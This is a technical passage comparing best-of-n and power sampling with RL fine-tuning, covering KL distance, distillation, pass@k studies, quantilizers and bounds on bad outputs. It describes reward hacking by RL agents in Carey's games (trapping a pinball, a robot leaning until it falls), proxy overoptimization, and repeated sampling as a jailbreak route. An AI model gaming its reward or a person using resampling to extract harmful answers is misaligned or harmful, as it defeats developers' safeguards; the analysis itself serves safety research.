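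Exact distillation also reproduces every mistake that sampling would make. If the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 6 nats, the fourth round of best-of-8 goes past the peak, just as drawing 4,096 answers would. In an experiment on small images, Ferbach and colleagues selected samples by a classifier's confidence and found that retraining amplified the classifier's biases. Fresh labels between rounds can correct the reward model, but the rounds then use different rankings and are no longer equivalent to a single best-of-$n^k$. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that log-rank rewards are harder to exploit than raw ones because they mainly discourage bad answers, but warn that too large an n eventually causes overoptimization.

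### Choosing the distance separately from the method

Training can also stop at a distance that sampling could reach. A model that distils best-of-8 perfectly is 1.20 nats from the reference and needs one draw per reply. For an imperfect copy, a simple bound still limits the distance. Best-of-n never makes an answer more than n times as likely as it was under the reference, so for any policy $\pi$

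$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\log n+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{bon}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{bon}}$ is the best-of-n distribution. A student within half a nat of best-of-8 is thus at most 2.58 nats from the reference. The second term is the divergence that variational best-of-n minimizes, and the one that BOND includes in its sum.

Even unlimited repetition need not take the model far. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, study a version of iterated best-of-n that mixes the reference policy back in after every round, and they prove that it converges. Suppose each new policy is proportional to the best-of-8 distribution of the current policy raised to the power $w$, times the reference raised to the power $1-w$. If the current policy is equivalent to best-of-$m$, the next one is equivalent to best-of-$m'$, with

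$$m'=(1-w)+8wm$$

With $w=0.1$, $m$ settles at 4.5, or 0.73 nats, however many rounds follow. With $w=0.12$, it settles at 22, or 2.1 nats. If every answer is rare, $m$ grows without limit when $w$ is $1/8$ or more. A small change in the mixture can therefore determine whether the model stays within reach of sampling.

Developers can choose how far fine-tuning moves a model, so a large divergence is not inevitable. They can then decide whether to use the compute for that movement during training or on every reply.

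### Power self-distillation

The same approach works without an external reward. Power sampling draws whole answers with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha>1$. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, show that this distribution is the tilted distribution when the reward is the model's own log-probability for the answer, with $\alpha=1+1/\beta$.

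Lowering the temperature gives a different distribution from power sampling, because it sharpens each token's probabilities without regard to what follows. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A 60% of the time and then chooses among ten equally likely endings. The other 40% of the time it starts with B, which has only one ending. With $\alpha=4$, the corresponding temperature of 0.25 raises A's probability to 84%. Power sampling gives B more than 99% of the time, because B's single answer has probability 0.4 and each of A's ten answers has only 0.06.

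Power sampling is slow, so Tomihari and Sato ran it once on 500 MATH training problems, stored the answers and fine-tuned the model on them. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 other problems.

| Model | Accuracy, standard sampling | Accuracy, temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.8% | 68.3% |
| After power self-distillation | 64.3% | 72.2% |

Power sampling from the original model reached 71.4%, so the distilled model matched it only at the lower temperature. The lower temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement, and distillation adds about four points.

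Tomihari and Sato prove that the accuracy of power sampling rises with $\alpha$ only while correctness and log-probability covary positively, meaning the model tends to give correct answers more probability than wrong ones. A randomly initialized model stayed at 0% accuracy. They also prove that a student distilled from power sampling is less accurate than power sampling itself by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the divergence of the power distribution from the student. This bound is ten percentage points when $D=0.02$ nats, but at 2 nats it reaches 100 points and is uninformative.

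Repeated rounds would compound here too, because raising a distribution to the power $\alpha$ twice is the same as raising it once to the power $\alpha^2$. For example, two exact rounds with $\alpha=4$ equal one with $\alpha=16$. But without a scorer, nothing corrects the model when its most probable answer is wrong, and further rounds only make that answer more likely.

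## Deciding whether sampling can replace fine-tuning

Whether sampling can replace fine-tuning depends mostly on how often the reference policy already succeeds. A developer can measure this before training, then check whether a scorer will be available for users' questions, and then compare the costs of sampling and fine-tuning.

### The distance a task requires

Suppose every answer to a prompt is either right or wrong, and the reference policy is right with probability $p$. Recall that the nearest policy that is always right keeps the right answers in their original proportions, at a divergence of

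$$\mathrm{KL}=-\log p$$

Any other policy that is always right is farther away, by exactly its divergence from the nearest one.

A policy that is right only some of the time can stay closer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives the minimum divergence for a policy that is right with probability $\mu$:

$$\mu\log\frac{\mu}{p}+(1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-p}$$

| Reference success rate | Nats to be always right | Nats to be right 90% of the time | Draws for a 90% chance of a right answer |
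|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 2.4 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 5.9 | 2,300 |
| One in a billion | 20.7 | 18.3 | 2.3 billion |

Best-of-n with an exact checker achieves this minimum if it picks at random among the draws that pass, because right answers then keep their original proportions relative to one another, as do wrong answers when every draw fails. Sampling therefore causes no more divergence than necessary on tasks with an exact checker, but the number of draws required grows in proportion to $1/p$.

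When success stays rare, the number of draws is a better guide than the divergence to how much compute sampling needs. Raising the success rate from one in a billion to 5% takes a divergence of at least 0.84 nats, but it takes 51 million draws. The divergence is low because it is an average over answers, and 95% of the answers hardly change in probability.

Developers should estimate $p$ separately for each prompt. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on half the prompts and 0.1% of the time on the rest, its average success rate is 45%. The distance calculated from that average is 0.8 nats, but the distance required for the harder prompts is 6.9 nats.

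When all $k$ draws fail, a statistical rule of thumb puts $p$ below about $3/k$ with 95% confidence. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses this rule. After 128 failures, $p$ is probably below 2.3%, which means the task needs at least 3.8 nats, but the failures don't set an upper limit, so it could need 5 nats or 50.

### Why training can miss the nearest policy

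A pass-or-fail reward gives the same score to every policy that always passes. A policy that repeats one right answer gets the same reward as one that gives all the right answers in their original proportions. A small KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of the policy closest to the original model, but only if the network can represent that policy.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with a toy model that writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and passes if the first and last match. The original model passes about 35% of the time, so the nearest policy that always passes is 1.05 nats away. The trained model chooses each token with access only to the one before it, so it can't check the last token against the first, but it can still pass by repeating the same token. With a penalty of $\beta=0.2$, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences of identical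 tokens. With $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% on one of those three. The six valid sequences with a different middle token, which make up about 49% of the nearest policy's answers, almost disappeared.

Fitting the same restricted model directly to the nearest policy, using the KL divergence in the opposite direction, kept much more variety, but the model passed only about 39% of the time. In this example the model could not have both variety and accuracy, and the reward favoured accuracy.

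Real language models condition on all earlier tokens, so they don't have this limitation. But for some simple checks, no model that generates text token by token can reproduce the nearest policy exactly. The paper presents collapse in real training as a qualitative prediction and does not prove it.

A fixed penalty also has very different effects on different prompts. With $\beta=0.23$, the tilted distribution is right 90% of the time on a prompt where the reference is right 10% of the time, but only about 7% of the time on a prompt where the reference is right 0.1% of the time.

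### A scorer for users' questions

Best-of-n needs a scorer that works on every question a user asks, while RL needs one only for its training prompts, and developers can choose prompts whose answers they know. Software tests and formal proof checkers can score answers to new problems. A scorer that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution can't, because users don't have solutions to the problems they ask about.

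Errors in the checker matter most when right answers are rare. If a checker passes every right answer and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, the share of passing answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

If the checker passes 1% of wrong answers ($f=1\%$), 84% of the answers that pass are correct when the reference succeeds 5% of the time, but only 9% are correct when it succeeds 0.1% of the time. Reaching 90% in the second case would require a checker that passes at most about one in 9,000 wrong answers. Drawing more answers would not help, because wrong answers would keep passing at the same rate.

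Without a scorer, a developer can take a majority vote or select answers by the model's own probabilities. Both fail when the model favours a wrong answer.

### An invented cost comparison

Suppose a service answers a million questions a day. It can draw 64 answers to each question from the original model, or train the model once on ten million samples and then draw one answer per question. These figures are invented, but the same comparison applies to any service.

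Best-of-64 generates 63 million more answers per day than the trained model would, so it takes less than four hours to generate ten million extra answers, the number generated for training. Training also has to score the samples and update the weights. If that makes each training sample take five times as much compute as an ordinary answer, the whole run takes as much compute as generating 50 million answers.

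| Questions per day | Extra answers per day with best-of-64 | Time until sampling has cost as much as training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63,000 | 2.2 years |
| 100,000 | 6.3 million | 8 days |
| 1 million | 63 million | 19 hours |

The table assumes that one answer from the trained model is as good as the best of 64 from the original. If it is only as good as the best of eight, training saves seven draws per question and, at a million questions a day, breaks even after about a week.

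Sampling can also take less compute than the table suggests. With a reliable checker, the service can stop at the first answer that passes. If the original model succeeds on 5% of draws and the service draws at most 64 times per question, it will average 19 draws and find a right answer 96% of the time.

The comparison leaves out the cost of scoring and the staff time that training takes. Developers may also have to repeat the training whenever they change the underlying model. Customers who can use a model only through its provider's interface may not be able to train it.

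### What base models can solve with many attempts

The best-known evidence that sampling could replace RL comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is right. Best-of-k would achieve this share with a perfect checker.

One study compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions on mathematics problems. The RL models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its RL version within 128 attempts. The study found the same pattern in programming and visual mathematics.

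The base model needs fewer attempts to match a single RL answer than to overtake the RL model at equal $k$. Where the two models' curves cross, the RL model has also had $k$ attempts, so it scores at least as high as it does with one. If the curves cross at 100 attempts, the base model matches one RL answer with 100 attempts or fewer.

A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, which could inflate these results. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems, those that a model answered correctly at least once but less than 5% of the time. The base model solved 25 of these problems and produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them.

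RL also seemed to make some problems harder to solve. As one run progressed, the success rate on training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256 attempts. A small KL penalty did not prevent this. It left the score for one attempt about the same and made the score for 128 attempts much lower. Raising the RL model's temperature to match the variety of the base model's answers did not close the gap between the two models either.

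*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined individual problems. After RL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 29 GSM8K problems that the original model had got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. With ordinary sampling, the original model solved these problems 23.5% of the time on average, and it solved each one within 64 attempts. Short training mostly improved answer format, and longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

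None of this shows that users could do without RL. Yue and colleagues explicitly use pass@k to study what a model could solve, not how useful it is in practice. A user who receives 128 answers to a mathematics problem still has to find the right one.

### Power sampling

Power sampling tries to remove the need for a scorer by favouring whole answers to which the model assigns high probability. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed a practical method. The sampler writes 192 tokens at a time and makes ten attempts to revise the text after each block. In each attempt, it picks a random earlier position, rewrites the text from there, and keeps or rejects the new version based on how likely each version is under the target power distribution and how likely the sampler was to propose it. With enough attempts, the results would follow the power distribution exactly.

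Karan and Du estimate that repeatedly rewriting the answer generates 8.84 times as many tokens as a normal answer. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, avoid this rewriting. Their sampler takes eight candidates for what comes next, generates eight short continuations of each, and uses these to adjust the candidates' probabilities. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, it took 0.22 minutes per prompt, compared with 2.5 minutes for the original method. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, rewrite only around points where the model is uncertain, and report speedups of up to 12.6 times with similar or better accuracy.

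The table gives the percentage of problems solved. MATH500 has 500 competition mathematics problems, HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The RL models trained only on mathematics.

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
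| Majority vote of 16 | 67.0 | 74.2 | 28.2 |
| Karan and Du's sampler | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| Ji and colleagues' sampler | 70.8 | 75.6 | 34.9 |
| RL | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | | | |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Majority vote of 16 | 78.9 | 59.1 | 38.4 |
| Karan and Du's sampler | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Ji and colleagues' sampler | 75.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 |
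| RL | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling uses no training or checker, yet it came within about four points of RL on mathematics. It did better than RL on programming, which the RL models had not been trained for. Its largest lead, 59.8 points on HumanEval for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, is weak evidence for power sampling because RL had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error. On GPQA, the standard error of a single score is about 3.4 points. Both papers give the two Qwen models identical starting scores on HumanEval and GPQA. This may be a mistake, so the size of the improvements on those benchmarks is uncertain.

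Simple methods account for much of the gain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, lowering the temperature gained 19.4 points, compared with 25.2 for Karan and Du's sampler, and a majority vote over 16 samples scored slightly higher than RL.

Lowering the temperature needs no extra draws, and it can move a model much farther than best-of-n can with a practical number of draws. Suppose the model gives one token 80% probability and another 20% at some position. A temperature of 0.25 raises the first to 99.6%, which adds 0.2 nats. A hundred such positions add 20 nats, and best-of-n would need over a billion draws to move the model that far. Sampling reach therefore limits selection among a given number of answers, but it doesn't limit every change that leaves the weights as they are.

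### What the samplers actually do

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, October 2026) argues that the samplers succeed without actually sampling from their target distribution. In its tests, Karan and Du's method behaved like a search for more and more likely text and often got stuck. Another method, Power-SMC, develops 64 partial answers in parallel and periodically copies the more promising ones. Within 64 tokens of each copying step, about eight of the 64 partial answers had nearly all the weight, and the final answers had only six distinct beginnings among them.

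They then compared Power-SMC with plain selection. One version of best-of-n drew 16 answers at low temperature and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Another kept the four most likely partial answers every 64 tokens and copied them to get back to 16. The table gives each method's score on MATH500.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
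|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Best-of-16 | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-16 with copying | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |

Selection with copying recovered nearly all of Power-SMC's gain. This comparison doesn't cover Karan and Du's sampler. Talwar and colleagues tested that sampler's convergence but not its accuracy.

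To test whether the power distribution itself is a good target, they also fine-tuned models to match it. This gave the best results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. It did not help consistently on Phi, and the raw Qwen model collapsed into very short answers. Each extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so the power distribution favours short answers. The samplers avoided this problem because they did not match the power distribution.

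No single exponent suits every question, either, because sharpening helps only where the model favours right answers. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, tried exponents from 1 to 16 on 20 MATH500 questions. The model reached perfect accuracy on one question at an exponent of 2, but did best on another at 16. Accuracy at the usual exponent of 4 was on average 17 percentage points lower than at each question's best exponent.

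Whether sampling can replace fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. Most best-of-n experiments, including WebGPT's, draw from a model that has already had supervised or instruction tuning, so they can show that sampling might replace a later RL stage, but not that it can replace all fine-tuning. Power-sampling studies more often use raw base models. Of the three models that Karan and Du tested, only Phi had instruction tuning. In Talwar and colleagues' results, the best sampler on the raw Qwen model reached 70.6%, below the 73.1% that the instruction-tuned version scored with one ordinary draw.

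### Does RL add abilities?

Yue and colleagues conclude that the RL methods they tested remain bounded by the base model. But they acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would produce a correct solution, so the claim that a base model can already solve a problem is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. They made 128 to 1,024 attempts, enough to detect success rates down to about one in a thousand, or 6.9 nats. If RL makes a one-in-a-billion solution common, it may be amplifying something the base model could already produce, but no user could have obtained that solution by sampling.

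*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar barrier during RL training. GRPO scores each answer relative to its group's average, so if every answer fails, every relative score is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With eight answers per group and a success rate of 0.1%, every answer fails in more than 99% of groups.

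Cai and colleagues overcame the barrier with a small amount of help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 answers to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned the model on the stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these problems, and then ran RL. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Training can therefore extend what a model solves, but some of the new knowledge here came from the stronger model.

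Partial credit can do the same without a teacher. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes tasks that Qwen3-4B-Instruct did not fully solve in any sampled attempt. Training first rewarded the share of tests each answer passed, then switched to rewarding only full solutions once they began to appear. For about 450 more steps, less than 1% of the model's attempts were full solutions. Its success rate then rose suddenly and ended almost 100 percentage points above the starting model's. Best-of-n could not have done this from the starting model, because none of the samples was a full solution.

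Wang and colleagues tested whether improving individual steps makes a long problem solvable, as in the earlier 30-step example. In their five-step example, raising each step's success rate from 30% to 70% raises the success rate for the whole problem from 0.24% to 16.8%. They trained models only on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The product of the single-step success rates predicted success on the whole problem fairly well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

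They count this as a new ability because they treat any success rate below 2.3% as effectively zero. By that standard, however, sampling could also supply the ability in the five-step example, since 76 draws from the original model, with a checker, would match one draw from the improved model. With 20 steps, it would take 23 million draws. RL should therefore have its clearest advantage on long tasks.

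Results for agents that act over many turns are consistent with this. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found for single answers. Their lead held for three RL algorithms and several models, on tasks including multi-turn programming.

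Hard mathematics problems give weaker evidence. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,024 attempts at problems from the AIME 2024 competition. On the hard subset, the base model solved none, a GRPO-trained model solved 25%, and a model trained with their method, which reverses the direction of the KL penalty, solved 35%. On the full competition, however, the GRPO model scored 74.4%, below the base model's 77.7%, so it failed some problems that the base model solved. The competition has 30 problems, so the hard subset probably contains about seven. If the researchers chose those problems because the base model had failed them, it might have solved some in another 1,024 attempts.

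Evidence from inside the network is less direct. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in RL but had one by the end. These features could reflect a new ability, or they could make an existing solution more reliable.

Nearly all these experiments use open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The results show that RL sometimes only makes a model produce its existing solutions more often, and sometimes lets it produce solutions that sampling could not practically find. They don't show which effect dominates in the much larger training runs behind leading commercial models.

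### Which method suits which task

Sampling is enough when the reference policy succeeds at least a few percent of the time, a reliable checker works on new questions, and the number of questions is modest. A programmer who needs one function that passes a good set of tests has little reason to train a model. Sampling can also help with problems that a model fails to learn through RL. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) finds that some examples stay unlearnable even when the model sometimes earns a reward on them. A sampler with a checker could return the rewarded answers.

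Fine-tuning is the better choice for a service that handles many requests, for questions without a usable scorer, and for tasks on which the reference policy almost never succeeds. Training on those tasks needs partial credit, easier problems, or examples from a stronger source. Sampling is also a poor fit for agents whose actions have lasting effects, because an agent can't make 64 bank transfers and keep only the best one. It can still be used for work that precedes the action, such as drafting an email 64 times and sending the best version.

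Many tasks need both fine-tuning and sampling. If fine-tuning raises a model's success rate from one in a billion to 5%, and a checker can identify correct answers, drawing up to 64 samples then raises it to 96%. If fine-tuning stalls at 5%, neither method could reach that rate alone with a practical amount of compute. Developers can also use sampling to choose training problems, as Cai and colleagues do, or distil the results of sampling into the model's weights.

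Adding sampling after RL helps less if RL has made the model's answers too similar. On MATH500 problems, Ji and colleagues found that 83% of an RL model's answers were duplicates, compared with 62.5% for power sampling from the base model. When they applied their sampler to DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, its score rose from 49.2% to 50.2% on MATH500 and from 52.4% to 54.9% on HumanEval. Without RL, DeepSeek-Math-7B gained about ten points on MATH500 from the same sampler.

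## What a limit on the number of samples guarantees about bad outputs

Best-of-n returns one of n answers sampled from the reference policy. A bad output can therefore become at most n times as likely as it was under that policy, however the scorer ranks the answers. RL fine-tuning does not guarantee such a limit.

### The n-times bound

Call some set of outputs bad, for example all answers that contain working malware, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a single draw from the reference policy is bad. Best-of-n can return a bad output only if at least one of its n draws is bad, so

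$$\Pr(\text{bad output})\le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\le n\varepsilon$$

The last step holds because the chance that at least one of n events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, best-of-64 returns a bad output at most 64 times in a million. The proof assumes nothing about the scorer, so the bound holds even if an attacker designed the scorer. The attacker does best by ranking every bad output above every good one, which gives a rate of exactly $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A scorer whose rankings are unrelated to whether an output is bad leaves the rate at $\varepsilon$.

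For a single answer, the bound implies that the density ratio is at most n, the same limit used earlier for distilled models. This limit also follows from Sessa and colleagues' exact formula for the probability of each answer.

When a sampler draws a varying number of answers, the average number of draws replaces n in the bound. The service in the earlier example, which stops at the first passing answer, averaged 19 draws, so it can make a bad output at most 19 times as common. A limit on KL divergence alone is a far weaker guarantee. A policy 3.17 nats from the reference, which is as far as best-of-64 can move, could give an output 27% of the time that the reference gives once in a million samples.

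### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the same kind of guarantee for AI agents in *Quantilizers* (2016). A q-quantilizer ranks possible actions by their estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution, such as the actions a person might take. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system for curing cancer. If its goal is badly specified, the highest-scoring plan might be to reduce cancer by spreading another fatal illness. A quantilizer would be less likely than a maximizer to choose that plan, because the plan is rare in the reference distribution.

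Ignoring ties at the threshold, a quantilizer gives each action in the top fraction q the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/q$ and every other action zero. Its density ratio is therefore never more than $1/q$. For any cost $c(y)$ that is never negative, this gives

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,c(y)$$

where $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the reference, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Nobody has to know what the cost function is. The guarantee is useful only if the reference policy is already tolerably safe, meaning that its own expected cost is small enough to multiply by $1/q$.

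Quantilizers also have the highest expected utility of any policy that meets this limit. A policy that gives any action more than $1/q$ times its reference probability breaks the limit for some cost function, so the best policy gives the highest-utility actions that much probability and the rest none.

Best-of-n is close to a quantilizer with $q=1/n$, but its density ratio reaches n only at the top rank. The table compares the two when rewards follow a standard normal distribution.

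| Method | Largest density ratio | Divergence (nats) | Average gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 |
| Random choice from the top 1/64 | 64 | 4.16 | 2.51 |
| Random choice from the top 1/40 | 40 | 3.69 | 2.34 |

A quantilizer can match the gain of best-of-64 while lowering the worst-case multiplier from 64 to 40, even though its KL divergence from the reference is larger. A smaller KL divergence therefore doesn't always mean a stronger guarantee against bad outputs.

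The rewind-and-repeat sampler described earlier is a quantilizer, but the developer has to know the threshold score. A developer who doesn't know the threshold can draw 640 answers and pick at random from the ten best. The multiplier is then 640/10, or 64 again, but this method draws ten times as many answers as best-of-64.

### Carey's tests

In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) examined when the guarantee applies and whether it helps in practice. Carey split true performance into the proxy reward and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and human demonstrations lose at most $k$ points to it on average, a q-quantilizer loses at most $k/q$.

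The guarantee weakens when the hidden part can also be good. Suppose half of the reference policy's actions do 100 points of hidden good and the other half do 100 points of hidden harm. The average is zero, so the reference looks harmless. But if the proxy favours the harmful half, a 0.5-quantilizer loses 100 points every time. The n-times bound therefore applies only if a developer counts all the harm the reference policy does, without subtracting its benefits. Carey proves that if the hidden part has no upper or lower limit, only exact imitation of the reference has any guarantee.

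The experiments used three simple games with deliberately flawed proxy rewards:

- In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded being far to the right, and the RL agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish.
- In Hopper, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and the RL agent leaned until it fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, and the RL agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

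Carey built the quantilizers by training networks to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. The quantilizers did better than the RL agents in all three games, but only the one with $q=0.01$ in Hopper was clearly better than a network that imitated all the demonstrations. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than that network in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

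The comparison with RL supports limited selection over unlimited optimization, but the comparison with imitation gives little evidence that selection was worthwhile. Carey's networks also only approximated quantilizers, and the guarantee does not cover approximations. Nor does it cover a model that distils best-of-n. An imperfect copy can produce some outputs more than n times as often as the reference policy does, because it generates its own outputs instead of choosing among the reference policy's samples.

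### Common faults and many replies

The bound guarantees little about faults that the reference policy already has. The table gives the highest possible rate of bad outputs, which occurs when the scorer ranks every bad output above every good one.

| Reference policy's rate | Best-of-4 | Best-of-64 | Best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0004% | 0.0064% | 0.1% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.64% | 9.5% |
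| 1% | 3.9% | 47% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 34% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Flattery, padding and confident errors are common in ordinary models, and a reward model may well score them highly. The bound allows almost all best-of-64 outputs to have such faults.

Training can also raise the reference policy's own rate of bad outputs. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) describes how to train a model for later use with best-of-n. Under its training objective, n − 1 answers can fail as long as one is excellent. This favors a wider spread of answers and can favor models that are less coherent on average. Any earlier measurement of $\varepsilon$ would not apply to the retrained model.

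Rare faults add up over many replies. A service that answers a million questions a day with best-of-64 could produce 64 one-in-a-million outputs daily, where single draws would produce one. If a single such output would be a catastrophe, the relevant figure is the number of replies times n times $\varepsilon$. With n = 64, keeping the chance of any bad output below 1% over a billion replies would require $\varepsilon$ below about one in six trillion.

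Attackers can increase the number of draws by repeating a request. Aminian and colleagues note that best-of-n sampling is also an effective way to jailbreak a model, or get it to produce what its safeguards should prevent. Someone who repeats a request until a harmful answer appears is running best-of-n with a different scorer. If the reference model gives such an answer once in a million draws, 10,000 single draws have a 1% chance of including one. With 10,000 replies from a best-of-64 service, the chance could be as high as 47%.

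### Selection at every step

Agents that write code or use a computer act over many steps, and a sampler could choose the best of several options at each one. The overall multiplier is then the product of the multipliers for each step. Best-of-8 over 20 steps draws only 160 options in all, but it allows a density ratio of up to $8^{20}$, about $10^{18}$, and a divergence of 24 nats.

Suppose the reference policy takes 20 steps, picking between two harmless-looking actions with equal probability at each, and one particular sequence of 20 actions causes serious harm. The reference policy follows that sequence about once in a million runs. If the scorer rates the next action in that sequence higher at every step, applying best-of-8 at each step selects that action in 255 of 256 cases and completes the sequence in 92% of runs. Choosing the best of eight complete runs would produce the sequence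 at most eight times in a million.

The compounding is much milder if a single bad action, such as deleting a database, causes the harm. If the reference policy's chance of taking that action is at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation the agent could reach, selection at each step makes it at most 8 times as likely. The chance that the agent takes it at least once in 20 steps is then at most $160\varepsilon$. But selection can lead the agent into situations that the reference policy would rarely have reached, and $\varepsilon$ may have to be higher to cover them.

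A developer could keep the overall multiplier at 64 by weakening the selection at each step. Over 20 steps, each step could have a multiplier of only 1.23, which means choosing at random from the top 81% of options, a very weak form of selection. MIRI also notes in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The same compounding lets methods from earlier sections move a model far with few draws, but it also weakens their guarantee. Choosing among four candidates for each of ten blocks of text can multiply the probability of a bad output by up to about a million, and ten exact rounds of distilling best-of-8 can multiply it by up to about a billion.

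### Overoptimization with a handful of samples

Overoptimization can happen even when n is small. Suppose an answer's gold reward equals its rank under the proxy, scaled from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of answers are worth nothing. The average gold reward is 0.45 for one draw and peaks at 0.62 for best-of-4, which is only 0.64 nats from the reference policy. Best-of-14 is worse than a single draw, and best-of-64 averages 0.04. These results are consistent with the n-times bound, because the reference policy gives worthless high-scoring answers 5% of the time.

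*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* analyses this effect and compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. Let $g(u)$ be the average gold reward of answers at proxy rank $u$. The gold reward under best-of-n stops rising where

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

The factor $1+n\log u$ is negative below rank $e^{-1/n}$, which is 0.984 for n = 64, and positive above it. Raising n therefore moves probability from ranks below this point to ranks above it. At the peak, this shift no longer improves the average.

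The average gold reward can change direction more than once as n grows, although the paper states a theorem that it has at most one turning point for any bounded gold reward. Suppose answers at ranks between 0.4 and 0.7 have a gold reward of 1, as do the top 0.1%, and all others have a gold reward of 0. The average then rises from 0.30 with one sample to 0.33 with two, falls to 0.04 with ten, and climbs to 0.63 with 1,000. The theorem does hold if the gold reward $g$ changes direction at most once as the rank increases. Otherwise, a developer who finds one peak can't assume it is the only one.

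In one of the paper's experiments, the proxy ranked answers to a single prompt correctly, except for the top-scoring ones, which it ranked in reverse. As n increased, the gold reward under best-of-n rose and then fell. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of 60,000 answers, a well-tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10% more gold reward than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a more realistic experiment, the proxies were small reward models trained on preference labels, a quarter of which were wrong in some runs. Some of these proxies also led to overoptimization, and for a proxy that always disagreed with the gold reward, the best choice was not to select at all.

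### Remedies for a flawed scorer

The paper's remedy, HedgeTune, finds the best n, or the best setting for soft best-of-n, from a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores. It needs the gold scores only once, for calibration, so they could come from a judge that would be impractical to use on every reply.

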